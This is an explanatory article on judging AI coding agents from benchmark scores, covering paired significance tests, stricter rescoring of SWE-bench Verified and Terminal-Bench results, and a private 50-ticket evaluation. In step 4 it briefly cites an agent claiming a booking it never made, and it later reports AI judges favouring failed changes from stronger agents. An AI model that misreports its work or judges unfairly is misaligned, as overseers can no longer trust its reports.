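Suppose model A passes 25 of 74 tasks and model B passes 16, which is close to the scores of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 3.0. If they had attempted separate sets of 74, the lead of 12 points would have a margin of about 14, so it could be chance. On the same tasks, an approximate test is whether

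|tasks only A passed − tasks only B passed| > 1.96 × √(tasks only one of them passed)

| | Only A passed | Only B passed | Difference | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's passes mostly overlap with A's | 11 | 2 | 9 | 7.1 |
| Little overlap | 20 | 11 | 9 | 10.9 |

The same lead is convincing in the first row but not in the second. Pairs of leading agents usually resemble the first row. Liu and colleagues found that, for a typical pair near the top of SWE-bench Verified, the stronger agent solved 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solved.

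Paired comparisons still can't distinguish the agents at the top of that leaderboard. Liu and colleagues tested the 29 neighbouring pairs among the best 30 submissions and found no significant difference in any. In a typical pair, the total scores differed by one task, but the two agents had different results on 61 tasks. With that many disagreements, a significant difference would have required a lead of about 15 tasks, or three percentage points. Huang compared the top ten using a rule that also required a lead of at least two points, and found no clear winner in 39 of the 45 possible pairs.

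A buyer needs results for each task to apply such a test, and SWE-bench publishes them. If a leaderboard gives only totals, the buyer has to use the wider margin. Grouping agents that the data can't separate is more accurate than ranking them, though a tie in such a test doesn't prove that two agents are equally good.

### What rescoring the same runs showed

Errors in the tests add to the uncertainty. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rechecked the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified using stricter tests that other researchers had written. For the typical agent, these tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that had originally passed. The rate varied between agents by about two points more than chance would explain, while neighbours on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

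The stricter tests reduced the group tied for first place from 23 agents to five, so better tests can help a buyer draw up a shortlist. But they did not establish the order of agents ranked next to each other. The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random did. Dong and colleagues treat the stricter tests as correct, though some of them may also reject good work.

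Pass/fail scoring also discards useful information. In 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, the test measures a quantity such as running time but records only whether it met a threshold. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks with four models and kept the measurements. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rate. On a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, all three passed every time, but Opus's typical solution made the program 10.9 times faster, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. On a task to recover a machine-learning model, the worst of the three had a typical error more than 35 times that of the best.

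These differences are large for anyone who cares about speed or accuracy, but they come from three attempts per task, and overall the measurements separated only one of the tied pairs. None of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Dong and colleagues sampled had a test of this kind, because a bug fix usually either works or doesn't.

Cost is more widely useful for breaking ties. Among agents with indistinguishable pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the typical cost of one attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 40% cheaper than Fable 5 and had almost the same score.

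### Why a harder benchmark can separate models more widely

Terminal-Bench presents version 3.0 as better than 2.1 at distinguishing the leading models from the rest. Its main example is Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, which grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
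| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

When two models both pass most tasks, few tasks remain on which the better one can pull ahead. Harder tasks allow a larger gap between their scores. But this example is a favourable one, because most of the wider spread comes from Fable 5 alone. The other five models were spread over 4.7 points on version 2.1 and 6.8 points on 3.0.

A wide gap doesn't prove that a benchmark measures the right thing, since a typing test would also separate programmers widely. Some capable agents ran out of time in version 3.0, which may have widened gaps in ways that wouldn't matter to a company with looser limits. Choosing tasks that earlier Opus models had failed could also lower Opus 4.8's score more than Fable 5's. To show that the wider gap is meaningful, someone would have to check whether independent judges also rate the work of version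 3.0's leading agents more highly.

A wider gap between scores is not always stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues removed the SWE-bench Verified tasks on which all of the top 20 agents had the same result. The scores of the top 30 then spanned 18.7 points instead of 8.8, but a statistical test still could not separate any neighbouring pair. Removing tasks that did not help to distinguish the agents widened the gaps without adding information about which agent was better.

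Raising the passing standard can also make a benchmark less informative about weaker models. Dong and colleagues tried this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming-contest problems. Recent leading models tied when they only had to match the median human. When the standard was matching the contest winner, the leading models split into two groups, but 89% of the models released before 2026 failed every problem. A buyer considering a cheaper model may learn more from an easier benchmark.

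### A private test with 50 closed tickets

Published scores can narrow the choice to two or three agents. To choose between those, the company can test them on its own work.

1. **Draw the tickets.** List every ticket that the team closed in, say, the past six months, and let a computer pick 50 at random. Nobody should swap out a boring or awkward one. If a ticket can't be rebuilt, replace it with the next random draw and record how often this happens.
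2. **Rebuild each one.** Restore the code as it was before the fix, with the original ticket text and the tools the programmer had. Remove the later project history, which contains the answer.
3. **Run the agents.** Use the software, settings and time limit that the company would use in practice. Decide beforehand whether a crash or timeout counts as a failure.
4. **Have the owners judge.** The people responsible for the code decide whether they would accept each change, without knowing which agent wrote it. Mixing in the original human fixes shows how strict they are. They should check the code and what it does, and ignore the agent's own summary. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked: the test is whether the reservation exists.
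5. **Compute the margin.** Compare the agents ticket by ticket.

Using a language model as the judge would save time, but its mistakes may favour one candidate. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), AI judges reviewed code changes from 35 agents on SWE-bench Verified. On comparable tasks, they were 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to accept a failed change if it came from one of the stronger agents. Huang cites a benchmark of web agents on which human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while an AI judge ranked GPT-4o first.

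Suppose the owners accept 31 of agent A's 50 changes and 22 of agent B's. A's acceptance rate is 62%, with a margin of 13 points, and B's is 44%, with a margin of 14. Those ranges overlap, but if the owners accepted only A's change on 12 tickets and only B's on 3, the difference is 9, which exceeds the 1.96 × √15 = 7.6 required by the rule above. The company can be fairly confident that A is better at this kind of ticket. If the split were 12 to 7 instead, the difference of 5 would fall short of the required 8.5, and the company would do better to choose on price and speed.

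Most of the cost is staff time. If rebuilding takes half an hour to two hours per ticket and judging takes 20 minutes per change, a test of two agents needs roughly 60 to 130 hours. At typical costs per attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 100 runs would add only $44 to $247, though long tickets could cost far more. The company can reuse much of the rebuilding work when it wants to test a new model.

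Fifty tickets are enough to find a large difference but not a small one. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tickets, so 200 would bring it down to about 7 points. The margin also applies only to tickets the team could rebuild, and it is too narrow if many of them come from the same part of the code. Owners may prefer a change that resembles their own fix, and a single attempt doesn't show how well an agent responds to comments.

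The most serious gap is that a small test can miss rare disasters, such as deleting data or breaking the login page. An agent that does neither in 50 tickets could still do so in as many as about 6% of tickets. A company that worries about such failures needs a separate test made up of tickets where they could happen.
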